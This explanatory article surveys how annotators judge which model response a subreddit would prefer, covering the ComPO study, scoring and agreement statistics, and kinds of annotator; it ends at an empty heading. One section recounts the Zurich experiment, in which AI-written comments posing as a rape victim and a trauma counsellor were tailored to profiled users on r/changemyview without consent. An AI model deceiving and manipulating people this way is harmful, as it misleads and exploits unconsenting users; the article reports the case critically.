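# How human annotators judge which model response an online community would prefer

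## What does it mean to judge a response by a community's standards?

Developers often tune language models on human choices between two responses to the same prompt. The people who choose, called annotators, usually say which response they themselves prefer. In a smaller line of research, they instead say which response a particular online community would prefer. The communities are mostly subreddits, the topic forums that make up Reddit. Each has its own members, rules and voting habits, and an annotator may not belong to the one in question.

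In early 2016 the top question on r/AskHistorians, a subreddit where volunteers answer the public's questions about history, was why so many medieval paintings show people battling large snails. Sadie Bergen wrote in the American Historical Association's magazine, *Perspectives on History* (2016), that a good answer on the forum had to be in-depth, grounded in legitimate sources and fully contextualised. The forum's rules, which Gilbert (2020) collected in *I run the world's largest historical outreach project*, also ban jokes and anecdotes. They require sources only when someone asks, though many people supply them anyway.

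Suppose a model writes two responses. Response A is six paragraphs long, discusses the manuscripts and the rival explanations, and cites its sources. Response B offers a two-sentence guess and a pun about escargot. The moderators of r/AskHistorians would delete B. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024), a study that trained models on the votes of different subreddits, points out that r/history gets similar questions but does not enforce such rules. B would stay up there, and members might well prefer it to A.

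### Liking, predicting and voting

An annotator who compares responses A and B has her own preference. She can also make a community judgement, which is her estimate of what the forum would prefer. The forum also has a record of upvotes and downvotes. Any one of these can differ from the other two. For example, she may enjoy the pun in B, know that r/AskHistorians would reject it, and then discover that B received 40 upvotes before a moderator removed it.

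The instructions determine whether an annotator reports her own taste or her estimate of the community's. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset called Community Alignment, for which 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India compared responses. Their instructions were to rely solely on their own opinion, so the dataset holds personal preferences despite its name. For *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Weerasooriya and colleagues asked people both whether a comment offended them and whether it would offend people who did not share their politics.

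*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes two ways an annotator can provide evidence about a community's preferences. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the dominant way of training models on annotators' choices between responses.) She can be good at detecting what the community thinks, or she can belong to a representative pool whose members report their own views. Opinion polls rely on representation, so respondents don't need to know what other people think. An outsider predicting what r/AskHistorians would prefer doesn't represent the community, so she can only provide evidence through her insight into its views.

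Votes may not be the right standard for checking an annotator's estimate of what a community prefers. The r/AskHistorians moderators whom Gilbert interviewed believed that most voters lack the expertise to judge an answer and vote according to their biases, and that early comments collect more votes whatever their quality. Dennis McClendon, one of the forum's recognised experts, complained that people who had once read a chapter on a topic would post what he graded a C-minus answer and get 30 or 40 upvotes, while eight or ten people saw his own, later answer.

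Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Too Good to Be Real?* with 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. Exposure, traffic and timing all affect vote counts, so they treat votes as signals of engagement rather than direct measurements of preference, and they rank each answer only against other answers to the same question. Reddit votes are also harder to interpret because the site's programming interface provides only the net score. In *CommunityBench*, a test of how well models predict subreddits' preferences, Lin and Wei (2026) point out that ten upvotes and five downvotes give the same score as 100 and 95, though voters favour the comment two to one in the first case and are almost evenly divided in the second.

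When an r/AskHistorians question reaches Reddit's front page, people who have never read the forum's rules arrive and vote. In one such thread that Gilbert analysed, only 39 of 723 comments survived moderation. Yet 91.6% of respondents to the moderators' own census, presumably mostly regulars, thought the moderators' efforts were about right. The moderators' decisions may therefore reflect what regulars want better than the votes do. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) has separate categories for community votes, experts who pick the best items from a pool, and gatekeepers who accept or reject items. A researcher who asks what r/AskHistorians "would prefer" has to decide which of these groups she means.

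### From a choice to a score

A pairwise preference is a judgement that one of two responses to the same prompt is better, or that they tie. Developers collect many such judgements and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that is higher for responses people are more likely to prefer.

The number has no unit. It gets its meaning from a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which converts the gap between two scores into a probability. For a prompt x, a community c and responses A and B, it reads:

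P(A over B) = σ(r(x,c,A) − r(x,c,B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Kumar and colleagues supply c by writing the subreddit's name in front of the question.

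Let x be the snail question, and suppose that when the community c is r/AskHistorians, the model scores A at 2.0 and B at −0.5. The gap is 2.5, and σ(2.5) is 0.92, so the model predicts that the forum would prefer A about 92 times in 100. If c changes to r/history while the question and both responses stay the same, the scores might be 0.3 and 0.7. The gap is then −0.4 and the probability that the forum prefers A is 0.40, so the model predicts that r/history would more often prefer B.

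The training loss for each label is −log of the probability the model gave to the response labeled as preferred. With the r/AskHistorians scores above, the loss is 0.08 if the label is A and 2.58 if it is B. A label that contradicts a confident prediction therefore changes the model's scores a lot, whether the label is correct or the annotator misjudged the forum.

Without c, the model has to give both forums the same gap. If half the labels come from each forum, its best prediction for this question is the average of the two probabilities, about 0.66. That is too low for r/AskHistorians, and it favors the wrong response for r/history.

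Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, using a frozen earlier copy of the model as a reference. Kumar and colleagues trained their main models this way, again putting the subreddit's name before the question.

### Why work at the level of a community?

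The main argument for community-level labels is an objection to the averaging in that last calculation. Kumar and colleagues argue that pooled preferences tune a model towards a hypothetical average user, whose taste may not match that of any actual group.

Pooling loses more when people disagree more, and the amount of disagreement varies a great deal between datasets. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines one dataset in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts. At least one of the five most prolific annotators dissented on 49% of the comparisons. Even so, the majority's choice matched each annotator's own between 81% and 87% of the time, which leaves limited room for a personalised model to improve on a pooled one. In a synthetic dataset with eight simulated users, agreement with the majority ranged from 33% to 93% across users.

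Collecting labels for each individual rather than for a community is difficult, mostly because every new person starts with no data. When Dong and colleagues tested how well methods adapt to newcomers, they gave the methods 30, 100 or 300 comparisons per person, but few people would sit through 300 comparisons before a model became useful to them. Privacy is the other obstacle, and Dong and colleagues mention datasets built from individuals' Reddit and Twitter data that their makers cannot release for this reason.

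Lin and Wei call the community level a "middle ground" because members share norms, so pooling their noisy individual behaviour gives a steadier signal. Pooling does not fully remove the privacy problem. Kumar and colleagues warn that a model that ties preferences to a named subreddit could still let someone infer sensitive information about its users' beliefs.

The weak point in this case is the assumption that members of a community want roughly the same thing. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this because Reddit does not publish individual votes. Lin and Wei assume it too, though their own data don't quite fit it. They estimated how support within a subreddit divides among an average of four candidate comments, and the mean entropy was 1.54, on a scale where unanimity is 0 and an even four-way split is 2. They chose the comments for contrast, which probably inflates the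 figure. Still, a community label is also an average, though over a smaller and more similar group. The measured benefit so far is also modest. Adding the subreddit's name raised the accuracy of Kumar and colleagues' reward models by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the topic.

### Agreement, and whether the labels are right

Researchers usually have several annotators judge each comparison and then report how far they agree. A raw percentage flatters them, because two people who flip coins between A and B will agree half the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

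κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. For each comparison, take the share of annotator pairs who gave the same label, then average over all comparisons. P_e is the agreement to expect by chance, found by squaring each label's overall share and adding up the squares. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here are three annotators on four comparisons:

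| Comparison | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator pairs who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | A | A | B | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | B | A | B | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | B | B | B | 3 of 3 |

Observed agreement is (1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1) / 4, or 0.67. Half of the twelve labels are A and half are B, so chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Kappa is then (0.67 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.33.

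Kappa also depends on how the labels are split between A and B. Suppose A had won all four comparisons, two unanimously and two by two votes to one. Observed agreement would still be 0.67, but because ten of the twelve labels would be A, chance agreement would rise to 0.72 and kappa would fall to −0.20. When one model beats another almost every time, a low kappa may be weak evidence that the annotators were careless.

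*Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) uses Krippendorff's alpha, a more general statistic of the same family. It can handle missing labels, any number of annotators, and rating scales as well as categories.

Agreement statistics measure reliability, meaning whether annotators agree with one another. They can't establish validity, which is whether the labels match what the community prefers. For example, three outsiders who all believe that r/history users prefer responses with footnotes could agree on every comparison and still be wrong about most of them.

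Pandita and colleagues found something similar in ratings of 2,338 comments on the YouTube videos of three American news networks. Republicans agreed with one another more when they predicted what would offend other political groups than when they reported what offended them personally. Yet their predictions for Democrats matched Democrats' own ratings less closely than Independents' predictions did. A shared stereotype would produce this pattern, though the study does not show that one caused it.

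Coyne goes further, arguing that agreement measures are inappropriate when annotators provide evidence about a population's preferences. A divided population should produce divided labels, so he would rather report the percentage of annotators who chose each response than a single winner. This seems right when community members report their own taste, but less so when outsiders predict a single outcome, such as which of two comments would get more upvotes. That question has a correct answer, so if annotators split over it, some of them are wrong.

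To test validity, researchers need something outside the annotators to compare the labels with. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared annotators' labels with those the posts' writers had given their own emotions, and found that annotators from the writer's own group scored better than those from outside it. A subreddit has no single author to ask, so researchers can either ask its members, who may disagree, or use the votes, which have the faults that the r/AskHistorians moderators complained of.

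## How does a complete protocol run, from recruitment to label?

The human evaluation of ComPO is the most fully documented of the published protocols for judging on a community's behalf. Kumar and colleagues published it in April 2025 in the proceedings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The paper's appendix contains the annotators' written guideline and a picture of their screen.

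The evaluation compared two models trained on the same votes. ComPO received the subreddit's name with each question, and the baseline did not. If the name helps, the subreddit's members should prefer ComPO's responses.

Nobody had posted these responses on Reddit, so they had no votes. Kumar and colleagues first used GPT-4 as an LLM judge, a language model that compares responses in place of a person. It picked ComPO's response over the baseline's between 55% and 62% of the time, depending on the topic. They then asked people to compare the responses, because they considered human judgements more reliable.

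### Recruiting the annotators

Kumar and colleagues hired annotators through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. All annotators had to live in the United States or the United Kingdom, use English as their primary language and be active on Reddit. Each forum also had its own filter, such as identifying as a woman for r/AskWomen or reporting conservative political beliefs for r/Conservative. Kumar and colleagues give only these two examples, so it isn't clear what qualified someone to judge r/AskHistorians or r/povertyfinance.

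Most people hired this way are proxy annotators, meaning they come from outside the community and resemble its members in some respect. Before starting, each annotator rated their familiarity with the forum as new, occasional or active. Kumar and colleagues report that 58% were at least occasional users, including 13% who used it daily. The other 42% were new to it.

The study doesn't give the total number of annotators. Its table lists three for each of eight forums, which would make 24, and those two percentages match 14 and 3 people out of 24. But the total may be higher if different people labelled different parts of a forum's questions.

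The eight forums formed four pairs, each on one topic: r/Conservative and r/AskALiberal; r/AskMen and r/AskWomen; r/History and r/AskHistorians; r/personalfinance and r/povertyfinance. Kumar and colleagues had also trained models on science forums, but left those forums out of the human evaluation because judging the answers takes specialised knowledge and the labels would have been unreliable. They kept r/AskHistorians, although judging its answers arguably takes specialised knowledge too.

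### Getting to know the forum

Newcomers had to browse the forum before judging responses for it, but the paper describes this step in two ways. In the main text, Kumar and colleagues say that annotators who weren't already part of the community spent 5 to 10 minutes reading posts and comments and noting the upvote counts. In the guideline, they told annotators to spend at least 10 minutes, with no exception for members. The guideline also lists more things to look for: the forum's atmosphere, and the types of answer, tone, length and formality that are well received there. Annotators probably followed the longer figure, since the guideline is what they read.

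Kumar and colleagues don't report checking whether anyone browsed, and the timings leave room for doubt. They released the work in batches of 10 questions from a single forum. From a pilot study, they estimated that a batch would take about 10 minutes, but annotators took from 3 to 20. Someone who finished in 3 minutes can't have spent 10 minutes browsing during the batch. She may have been a regular on the forum, browsed before an earlier batch or outside the recorded time, or skipped the browsing.

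The pay gave newcomers some reason to guess instead of doing the browsing the guideline called for, unless that browsing was paid separately. Kumar and colleagues set a fixed payment for each batch, based on an estimate of 10 minutes and an hourly rate of $15 or more. At exactly $15 an hour, a batch paid $2.50. An annotator who finished in 3 minutes would have earned the equivalent of $50 an hour, and one who took 20 minutes would have earned $7.50 an hour.

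### The question on the screen

Suppose an annotator is a woman who uses Reddit but has never read r/AskWomen. After finishing her browsing, she opens her first item, the one Kumar and colleagues reproduce in their appendix. The heading is a question about which response will get more upvotes in r/askwomen. Below it are the title and text of a post by someone who plans to read about feminism over the summer and wants to know which book changed people's way of thinking.

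The two responses appear side by side in random order, with nothing to identify the models. Response 1 is written in the voice of someone who isn't much of a reader. She credits the subreddit for most of what she knows about feminism and recommends its FAQ. Response 2 names Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* and explains in one sentence why the novel mattered.

She can choose response 1, response 2 or a tie, and she can tick a box beside either response to mark it as gibberish. Keys 1 to 5 cover these options and the arrow keys move between items, which helps explain how someone could judge ten items in 3 minutes. If she forgets the rules, she can hover over a line at the bottom of the screen to see the guideline again.

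She would probably pick response 2 here, because the post asks for a book and only response 2 names one. But she could have picked it without having seen r/AskWomen, because a response that answers the question would do better on most forums. The label doesn't record whether she was thinking about the community or about ordinary helpfulness.

The guideline's central rule is that annotators should judge by what the community would prefer, not by their own preferences. For hard cases, Kumar and colleagues suggest imagining the most typical member of the community and considering which response that person would upvote.

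Kumar and colleagues also told annotators to treat factual errors and incorrect numbers as minor, but to penalise a response heavily if it contradicted itself. They don't explain this rule. Perhaps they wanted to spare annotators the work of checking facts, and many voters don't check them either. But the rule applied to all eight forums, and it fits some of them badly. A wrong date matters a great deal on r/AskHistorians, and a wrong number can make advice on r/personalfinance worthless. On those forums, an annotator who follows the rule may have to set aside what she knows about the community.

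The other two rules covered ties and gibberish. Annotators were to use the tie option for fewer than 10% of their items. If a response was nonsensical or very repetitive, they were to tick its gibberish box and still choose the response that would get more upvotes, even when both were gibberish.

### From four annotators to three labels

Kumar and colleagues assigned four annotators to each batch. If the four agreed very little, the researchers treated this as a possible sign of low effort and opened more places, up to six in total. They then kept only the three annotators who agreed most with one another. This selection raises the measured agreement, and it probably affected nearly all of the data because every batch began with four places.

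The final set has 30 questions for each forum except r/Conservative, which has 29 (its whole test set contained only 36). That makes 239 questions and, with three labels each, 717 labels. Paying four annotators $2.50 each for each of the 24 batches comes to $240, or $360 if every batch had needed six annotators, before any platform fees.

Agreement on those 717 labels varied by forum:

| Forum | Topic | Questions | Fleiss' kappa |
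|---|---|---|---|
| r/History | History | 30 | 0.582 |
| r/AskMen | Gender | 30 | 0.391 |
| r/personalfinance | Finance | 30 | 0.370 |
| r/AskHistorians | History | 30 | 0.347 |
| r/AskWomen | Gender | 30 | 0.347 |
| r/Conservative | Politics | 29 | 0.310 |
| r/AskALiberal | Politics | 30 | 0.276 |
| r/povertyfinance | Finance | 30 | 0.262 |

The mean kappa is 0.36, or 0.33 without r/History. If ties count as a third label, a kappa of 0.36 means that two annotators gave the same label about 60% of the time, compared with about 38% expected by chance.

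r/AskHistorians sits in the middle of the table, which is a little surprising because its strict rules might make its preferences easier to predict. The models in this study were small, with 7 billion parameters, and perhaps neither often wrote an answer that the forum's moderators would have kept. If so, annotators were often choosing between two responses that the moderators would have removed. With only 30 questions per forum, the differences between neighbouring rows may also be noise.

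### What the annotators chose

On average, annotators favoured ComPO in 46.5% of labels and the baseline in 37.1%. Excluding ties, ComPO won about 56% of the time, close to its win rate on most topics when GPT-4 was the judge.

The two shares leave 16.4% of the labels, which should all be ties because the form offered no other answer. The same subtraction gives 22% on r/Conservative and 12% on r/AskWomen. So annotators used the tie option more often than the 10% limit Kumar and colleagues had set in their guideline.

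Kumar and colleagues single out ComPO's results on those two forums as especially good. On r/Conservative, annotators chose ComPO in 50.6% of labels and the baseline in 27.6%. On r/AskWomen, the figures were 51.1% and 36.7%. They cite earlier research in which language models leaned liberal and reflected men's voices more than women's, and suggest that naming the community can help correct this for less dominant groups.

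That is plausible, but it rests on few labels. The r/AskWomen percentages correspond to 46 labels against 33, from 30 questions. If seven of the 46 had favored the baseline instead, the baseline would have been ahead. The r/Conservative result is more secure, at 44 labels against 24, though switching ten of the 44 would have made it a tie. Kumar and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests for the human evaluation.

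ComPO's lead may also partly reflect its fewer broken responses rather than any community's taste. At least one annotator marked 14.2% of its responses as gibberish, compared with 18.8% of the baseline's, or roughly 34 responses against 45. Annotators still had to choose a winner on those questions, and they presumably chose the response that made sense. The baseline's 11 extra broken responses correspond to 33 labels. If all 33 went to ComPO, they would account for about half of its overall lead of some 67 labels. Kumar and colleagues don't report the result with the flagged responses removed.

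The same ambiguity appears in the paper's examples of questions on which all three annotators preferred ComPO. On r/Conservative, someone asks for a news source that is right about 90% of the time. The baseline recommends CNN, the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the BBC, among others. ComPO suggests *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News. Here the preference clearly depends on the forum, although nobody would need to browse it for ten minutes to see that.

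On r/AskMen, a poster wants to take charge of her own happiness while letting her partner believe that he can make her happy. The baseline's whole response is "You don't make me happy, you make me less sad." ComPO's response is several sentences of relationship advice, none of it very good. Three annotators could agree on which response is better without knowing anything about r/AskMen.

The r/AskALiberal example, about whether racial profiling at airports is acceptable, lies somewhere in between. The baseline response defends profiling as pragmatic and then appears to argue for judging people by their behaviour instead, while ComPO's response is that the government shouldn't search people because of their race. An annotator might prefer ComPO's response because liberals would agree with it, or because she was following the guideline to penalise self-contradiction.

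### Checking the labels against something else

Results were mixed on the history forums, even though GPT-4 had favoured ComPO more strongly on history than on any other topic, at 62%. Kumar and colleagues speculate that they had too little history data to train on, or that the model was too small. Either could explain why ComPO did poorly with people, but not GPT-4's strong preference for it. Careless annotation is an unlikely explanation, at least for r/History, where agreement was the highest of any forum. GPT-4 and the annotators may have judged history answers by different criteria.

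Across all eight forums, the annotators' majority label matched GPT-4's choice 69.8% of the time. Chance alone would give about half, so the relationship is real but moderate. The annotators and GPT-4 had slightly different tasks. GPT-4 had no tie option, and Kumar and colleagues asked it which response the subreddit would upvote more but ended the prompt by asking for the best output in terms of quality and relevance. They don't say how they counted questions on which most annotators chose a tie or all three disagreed.

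Agreement between the annotators and GPT-4 can't establish that either understands the forum. Kumar and colleagues could have run a better check using pairs of real comments with known vote counts, which they had set aside to test their reward models. About 7,000 of those pairs came from these eight forums. They could have added a few to each batch and counted how often annotators picked the comment with more votes. Votes are a doubtful measure of what a community values, but they would have been the right standard here because the annotators were predicting votes.

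The study's public dataset, *compred*, comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where some of the team worked. In May 2025 it contained the vote-derived pairs and the test questions, but its file list showed no human labels. Without those labels, other researchers can't tell which questions divided the annotators, or whether regular users of a forum judged differently from people who had just discovered it.

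Kumar and colleagues write that ideally they would have asked the community members themselves, but that recruiting enough of them from every subreddit proved too difficult. In the main text, they call a kappa of 0.36 reasonable for such a difficult and subjective task. In their discussion of limitations, they call the agreement relatively low, describe the labels as a proxy estimate of what the community as a whole would prefer, and concede that the annotators' choices may not hold more generally. They attribute this to the subjectivity of preferences, but some of it could also be error, given that four in ten annotators had never used the forum before.

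## Who can judge on a community's behalf?

Kumar and colleagues wanted community members as annotators but mostly used people who resembled members. Other researchers faced the same problem and used other kinds of annotators, so there are five groups to choose from.

| Annotators | Cost | Access | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Ordinary survey pay, plus the time it takes to get permission | Moderators may remove survey posts, and small forums have few members on paid survey sites | Active members answer, while people who only read the forum don't |
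| Moderators | Mostly goodwill, since they are volunteers | A handful per forum, easy to message but free to refuse | Attention to what breaks the rules |
| Subject experts | Probably the highest hourly rate | Few people, slow to find | Professional standards of accuracy or safety |
| Demographic look-alikes | About $12 to $15 an hour | Easy for common traits, hard for rare combinations | Their own taste, or a stereotype of the group |
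| General crowd workers | About the same | Immediate | Ordinary helpfulness, whatever the forum |

Much of the last column is inferred rather than measured, because none of the studies below had all five groups compare the same responses.

### Asking the members

He, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT*, tried asking community members directly. They were training language models to answer survey questions as the members of eight subreddits would, five political and three about diet and eating. GPT-4o used samples of each forum's comments to write the test questions and the forum's expected answers. To find out whether real members would give those answers, the researchers posted the questions on the subreddits. Moderators immediately removed the posts, and on some forums they also banned the researchers' accounts. The researchers don't mention asking for permission first.

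He and colleagues then turned to seven other people. The four who answered for the political forums followed political news closely and knew the parties' platforms. The three who answered for the diet forums were active in dieting communities and knew the subject well. He and colleagues screened candidates by having them answer some of the questions and checking the answers for consistency and accuracy, but they don't explain what counted as accurate. If they checked against GPT-4o's answers, the screening would have favoured people who already agreed with GPT-4o, and that agreement was what they wanted to test.

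One of the political annotators answered for r/Liberal, r/Conservative, r/Anarcho_Capitalism and r/AskThe_Donald, and nobody is a typical member of all four. In Coyne's terms, this person was there to detect what each forum's members think and could not represent them. The same person was the only annotator for r/AskThe_Donald, and r/NeutralPolitics had none. Where several people covered a forum, they discussed their disagreements and submitted one set of answers, so there is no way to tell how often they had differed.

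The annotators' answers matched GPT-4o's on 75% of the 20 political questions for r/Liberal, 65% for r/Anarcho_Capitalism and 55% for the two right-leaning forums. On the 10 diet questions, they matched on 70% for r/keto, 60% for r/WeightLossAdvice and 50% for r/EDAnonymous, a support forum for people with eating disorders. Each question had four options, so guessing would give about 25%. He et al. describe the agreement as strong for most of the forums, which seems generous because one diet question changes the result by ten percentage points. The test also had no forum members to judge who was wrong when the annotators and GPT-4o disagreed.

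### Posting the responses and counting votes

A researcher could do without annotators by posting model responses on the forum and counting the votes. A team from the University of Zurich did something close to this on r/changemyview, where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). The team posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the forum, which had over 3.8 million members (The Express Tribune, *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*). The team wanted to know whether the comments changed people's minds, but the same set-up could be used to count upvotes.

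The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them. They told the members the following month in a post that the AI Incident Database (2025) archived as *META*. The forum doesn't allow undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators wrote that they would have refused permission. Some of the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers had also used a language model to infer posters' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, and tailored arguments to those traits.

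A university spokeswoman confirmed to The Washington Post (2025) that a faculty ethics committee had reviewed the wider project in 2024. After the moderators complained, the principal investigator received a formal warning, and the committee promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before experiments. But the university told the moderators that the risks had been minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Reddit issued "formal legal demands" against the researchers, 404 Media reported in an update to *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

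Someone who only wanted to compare two models could leave out the invented identities and the profiling. That would remove the worst of the deception, but the comments would still break the forum's rule, and the people voting wouldn't have agreed to take part. Labelling the comments as AI-written would fix the rule violation on forums that allow disclosed AI, but it would spoil the measurement because members would be voting on the label as well as the text. The Zurich team gave a similar reason for hiding the AI's role, saying that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible.

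Secret experiments may also distort the votes that other researchers rely on. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Gilbert, who had earlier studied r/AskHistorians, asked whether people on r/changemyview would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. Members who suspect a bot wrote a comment may well downvote it for that reason alone.

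Researchers can still work with a community's members. One of the moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to give researchers data and help, especially if the researchers explained their plans beforehand, and pointed to a list of studies the forum had taken part in. The moderators also contrasted the Zurich experiment with OpenAI's work on persuasion, which used a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. But a downloaded copy has no votes on a model's new responses, so someone still has to judge those.

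### Asking the moderators

Moderators are an obvious choice. They know the written and unwritten rules, and they see the comments they remove, which most members never do. None of the studies described here asked moderators to compare model responses, so there are no figures for their agreement or typical pay on this task.

Moderators are likely to be biased by their job. They decide whether a comment may stay up, while an annotator making a pairwise comparison judges which of two comments the members would like more. On r/AskHistorians, where the standard for staying up is very high, the two judgments may often agree. On a forum with looser rules, both comments would usually be allowed, so a moderator's experience of removing comments would help less. A forum also has few moderators, and they discuss borderline cases. Three of them might therefore agree closely because they had already settled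 on a common policy, whether or not the members share it.

A forum like r/changemyview poses a further difficulty because its moderators describe the rejection of undisclosed AI as a core value. If they know that a model wrote both responses, they may not want either. The researcher would have to ask them to imagine that a person wrote the comments, and it isn't clear how well anyone can do that.

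### Asking experts

In some communities, asking members for their preferences could hurt them. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) adapted models to eating-disorder support communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums, and to communities on the Russian social network VKontakte that collect and discuss documentation of conflicts. They trained on the kinds of posts each community accepts and collected no preference labels from members, partly because explicit annotation in eating-disorder communities raises problems of consent and could re-traumatise people.

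Gerard and Volkova needed human judgements to check their results, so they used three subject experts per community. The experts judged 200 examples, 50 from each of the four settings. Each example paired a model's response with a real response from a community member in the same context. The experts compared the two on relevance, meaning whether a response suited the prompt and the community's norms, and on authenticity, meaning whether it matched the community's usual tone and way of interacting. Gerard and Volkova then compared the experts with a panel of three LLM judges.

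| Community | Agreement among experts (Krippendorff's alpha) | Rank correlation between experts and LLM judges | LLM judges match the expert majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 0.46 | 0.50 | 77.9% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 0.42 | 0.48 | 74.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 0.44 | 0.52 | 79.1% |
| Conflict documentation, VKontakte | 0.51 | 0.55 | 82.0% |
| Overall | 0.46 | 0.51 | 78.4% |

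The alpha of 0.46 isn't directly comparable with the mean kappa of 0.36 in ComPO. Gerard and Volkova used a version of alpha that gives partial credit for near misses, while Kumar and colleagues had dropped the annotators who agreed least. We can conclude only that the experts agreed moderately and still differed a good deal.

Gerard and Volkova conclude that the LLM judges were as reliable as an additional human annotator. The figures fit that conclusion if "reliable" means agreeing with experts. The experts could still have been wrong about the community, and the design offered a partial check on this. One response in every pair was real, so an expert who knew the community's voice should usually have judged that response the more authentic one. Gerard and Volkova don't report how often this happened.

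Gerard and Volkova also don't explain who the experts were or how they found them. Clinicians and other medical professionals helped to prepare the eating-disorder data, and perhaps people like them did the judging. If so, we should expect a clinical bias. Gerard and Volkova point out that a question about weight loss calls for different answers in a medical advice forum and in a peer support community. A clinician knows what an answer in the advice forum should look like, but may not know as well as a member does what gets a warm reception in the support community. A developer may reasonably prefer the clinician's judgement on a forum where bad advice is dangerous, but the labels then record what a clinician thinks the members should get, which may differ from what they want.

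### Experts, students and crowd workers on the same task

The remaining evidence comes from three studies of other annotation tasks: rating arguments, predicting offence and reading emotions. No one in these studies judged model responses for a forum, so they provide only indirect evidence about such judgements.

*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) compares three groups who rated the same 304 online debate arguments from 1 to 3. For overall quality, agreement (alpha) was 0.44 among experts, 0.23 among students new to the task and 0.14 among crowd workers. Pooling the groups lowered agreement to 0.13 for experts and students together, and to 0.08 for students and crowd workers.

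Romberg and colleagues then imagined a model that had learned one group's average ratings perfectly, and worked out how far it would miss another group's. On a scale two points long, the average error was 0.43 points between experts and crowd workers, and 0.69 between experts and students. The experts' and crowd workers' averages followed the same general trend, while the students' bore almost no relation to either. This is odd, since one would expect students to fall between the other two. It should worry anyone who recruits students because they are nearby. Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 datasets and found 22 whose makers had used students or whoever was available.

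It also shows that a group's average rating can be useful even when its members' individual ratings are noisy. Crowd workers agreed with one another least, but ten of them rated each argument, and averaging cancels some of the noise. The number of raters may not fully explain the result, because an argument could have up to ten student ratings too. Still, a study with three crowd workers per item, like ComPO, benefits much less from averaging.

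The experts' high agreement also deserves some suspicion, because they had developed the list of quality criteria themselves and so began the task with a shared idea of what each one meant. In a second dataset of 538 arguments, their lead over crowd workers was much smaller, with an alpha of 0.25 against 0.17. A panel of specialists who judge for a forum might likewise agree because they trained in the same profession, which would make them look more trustworthy than they are.

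### Predicting for a group one doesn't belong to

Weerasooriya and colleagues published data in 2023 that test outsiders more directly, pairing people's own ratings of offence with their predictions for people of other politics. Pandita and colleagues compared those predictions with the target group's actual ratings. Their measure of agreement between two groups works like the usual measure within one group, with 0 meaning chance agreement, so the last two columns below are on roughly the same scale.

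| Who predicted | For whom | Agreement with the target group's own ratings | Agreement within the target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independents | Democrats | 0.183 | 0.176 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.140 | 0.176 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.163 | 0.139 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.127 | 0.139 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.171 | 0.208 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.145 | 0.208 |

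Independents predicted partisans' ratings surprisingly well. Their guesses about Democrats matched Democrats' own ratings about as closely as one Democrat's ratings matched another's, and their guesses about Republicans were slightly better. Partisans did worse at predicting the other side's ratings, and Democrats predicting for Republicans did worst. An outsider's accuracy therefore seems to depend on both the outsider's own affiliation and the group they are predicting for, although few of the differences in the study were statistically significant.

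Every number in the table is also very low. Democrats barely agreed with each other about what was offensive, so even someone who understood Democrats perfectly could not have predicted a particular Democrat's answer. Likewise, if a subreddit's members are divided over two responses, no choice of annotator will produce a label that most of them would endorse.

Pandita and colleagues suggest that a team on a limited budget might hire slightly more Independents, but they caution that some offensive comments use coded language aimed at one marginal group, which most other people don't notice. The average outsider can score well across a dataset and still miss those comments. Forums also have their own coded language, though it is usually more innocent. Discussions on diet subreddits, for example, are full of insider jargon, according to He and colleagues. An outsider who can't follow a response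 can't tell how members would take it.

For a subreddit, the counterpart of an Independent might be someone who reads the forum and its rivals but isn't loyal to any of them. The annotator that He and colleagues used for four political forums may have been such a person. ComPO did the opposite for r/Conservative, screening for annotators with a strong partisan identity. That makes sense when partisans judge for their own side, but nothing in the table suggests they would judge well for another.

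### What a shared trait is worth

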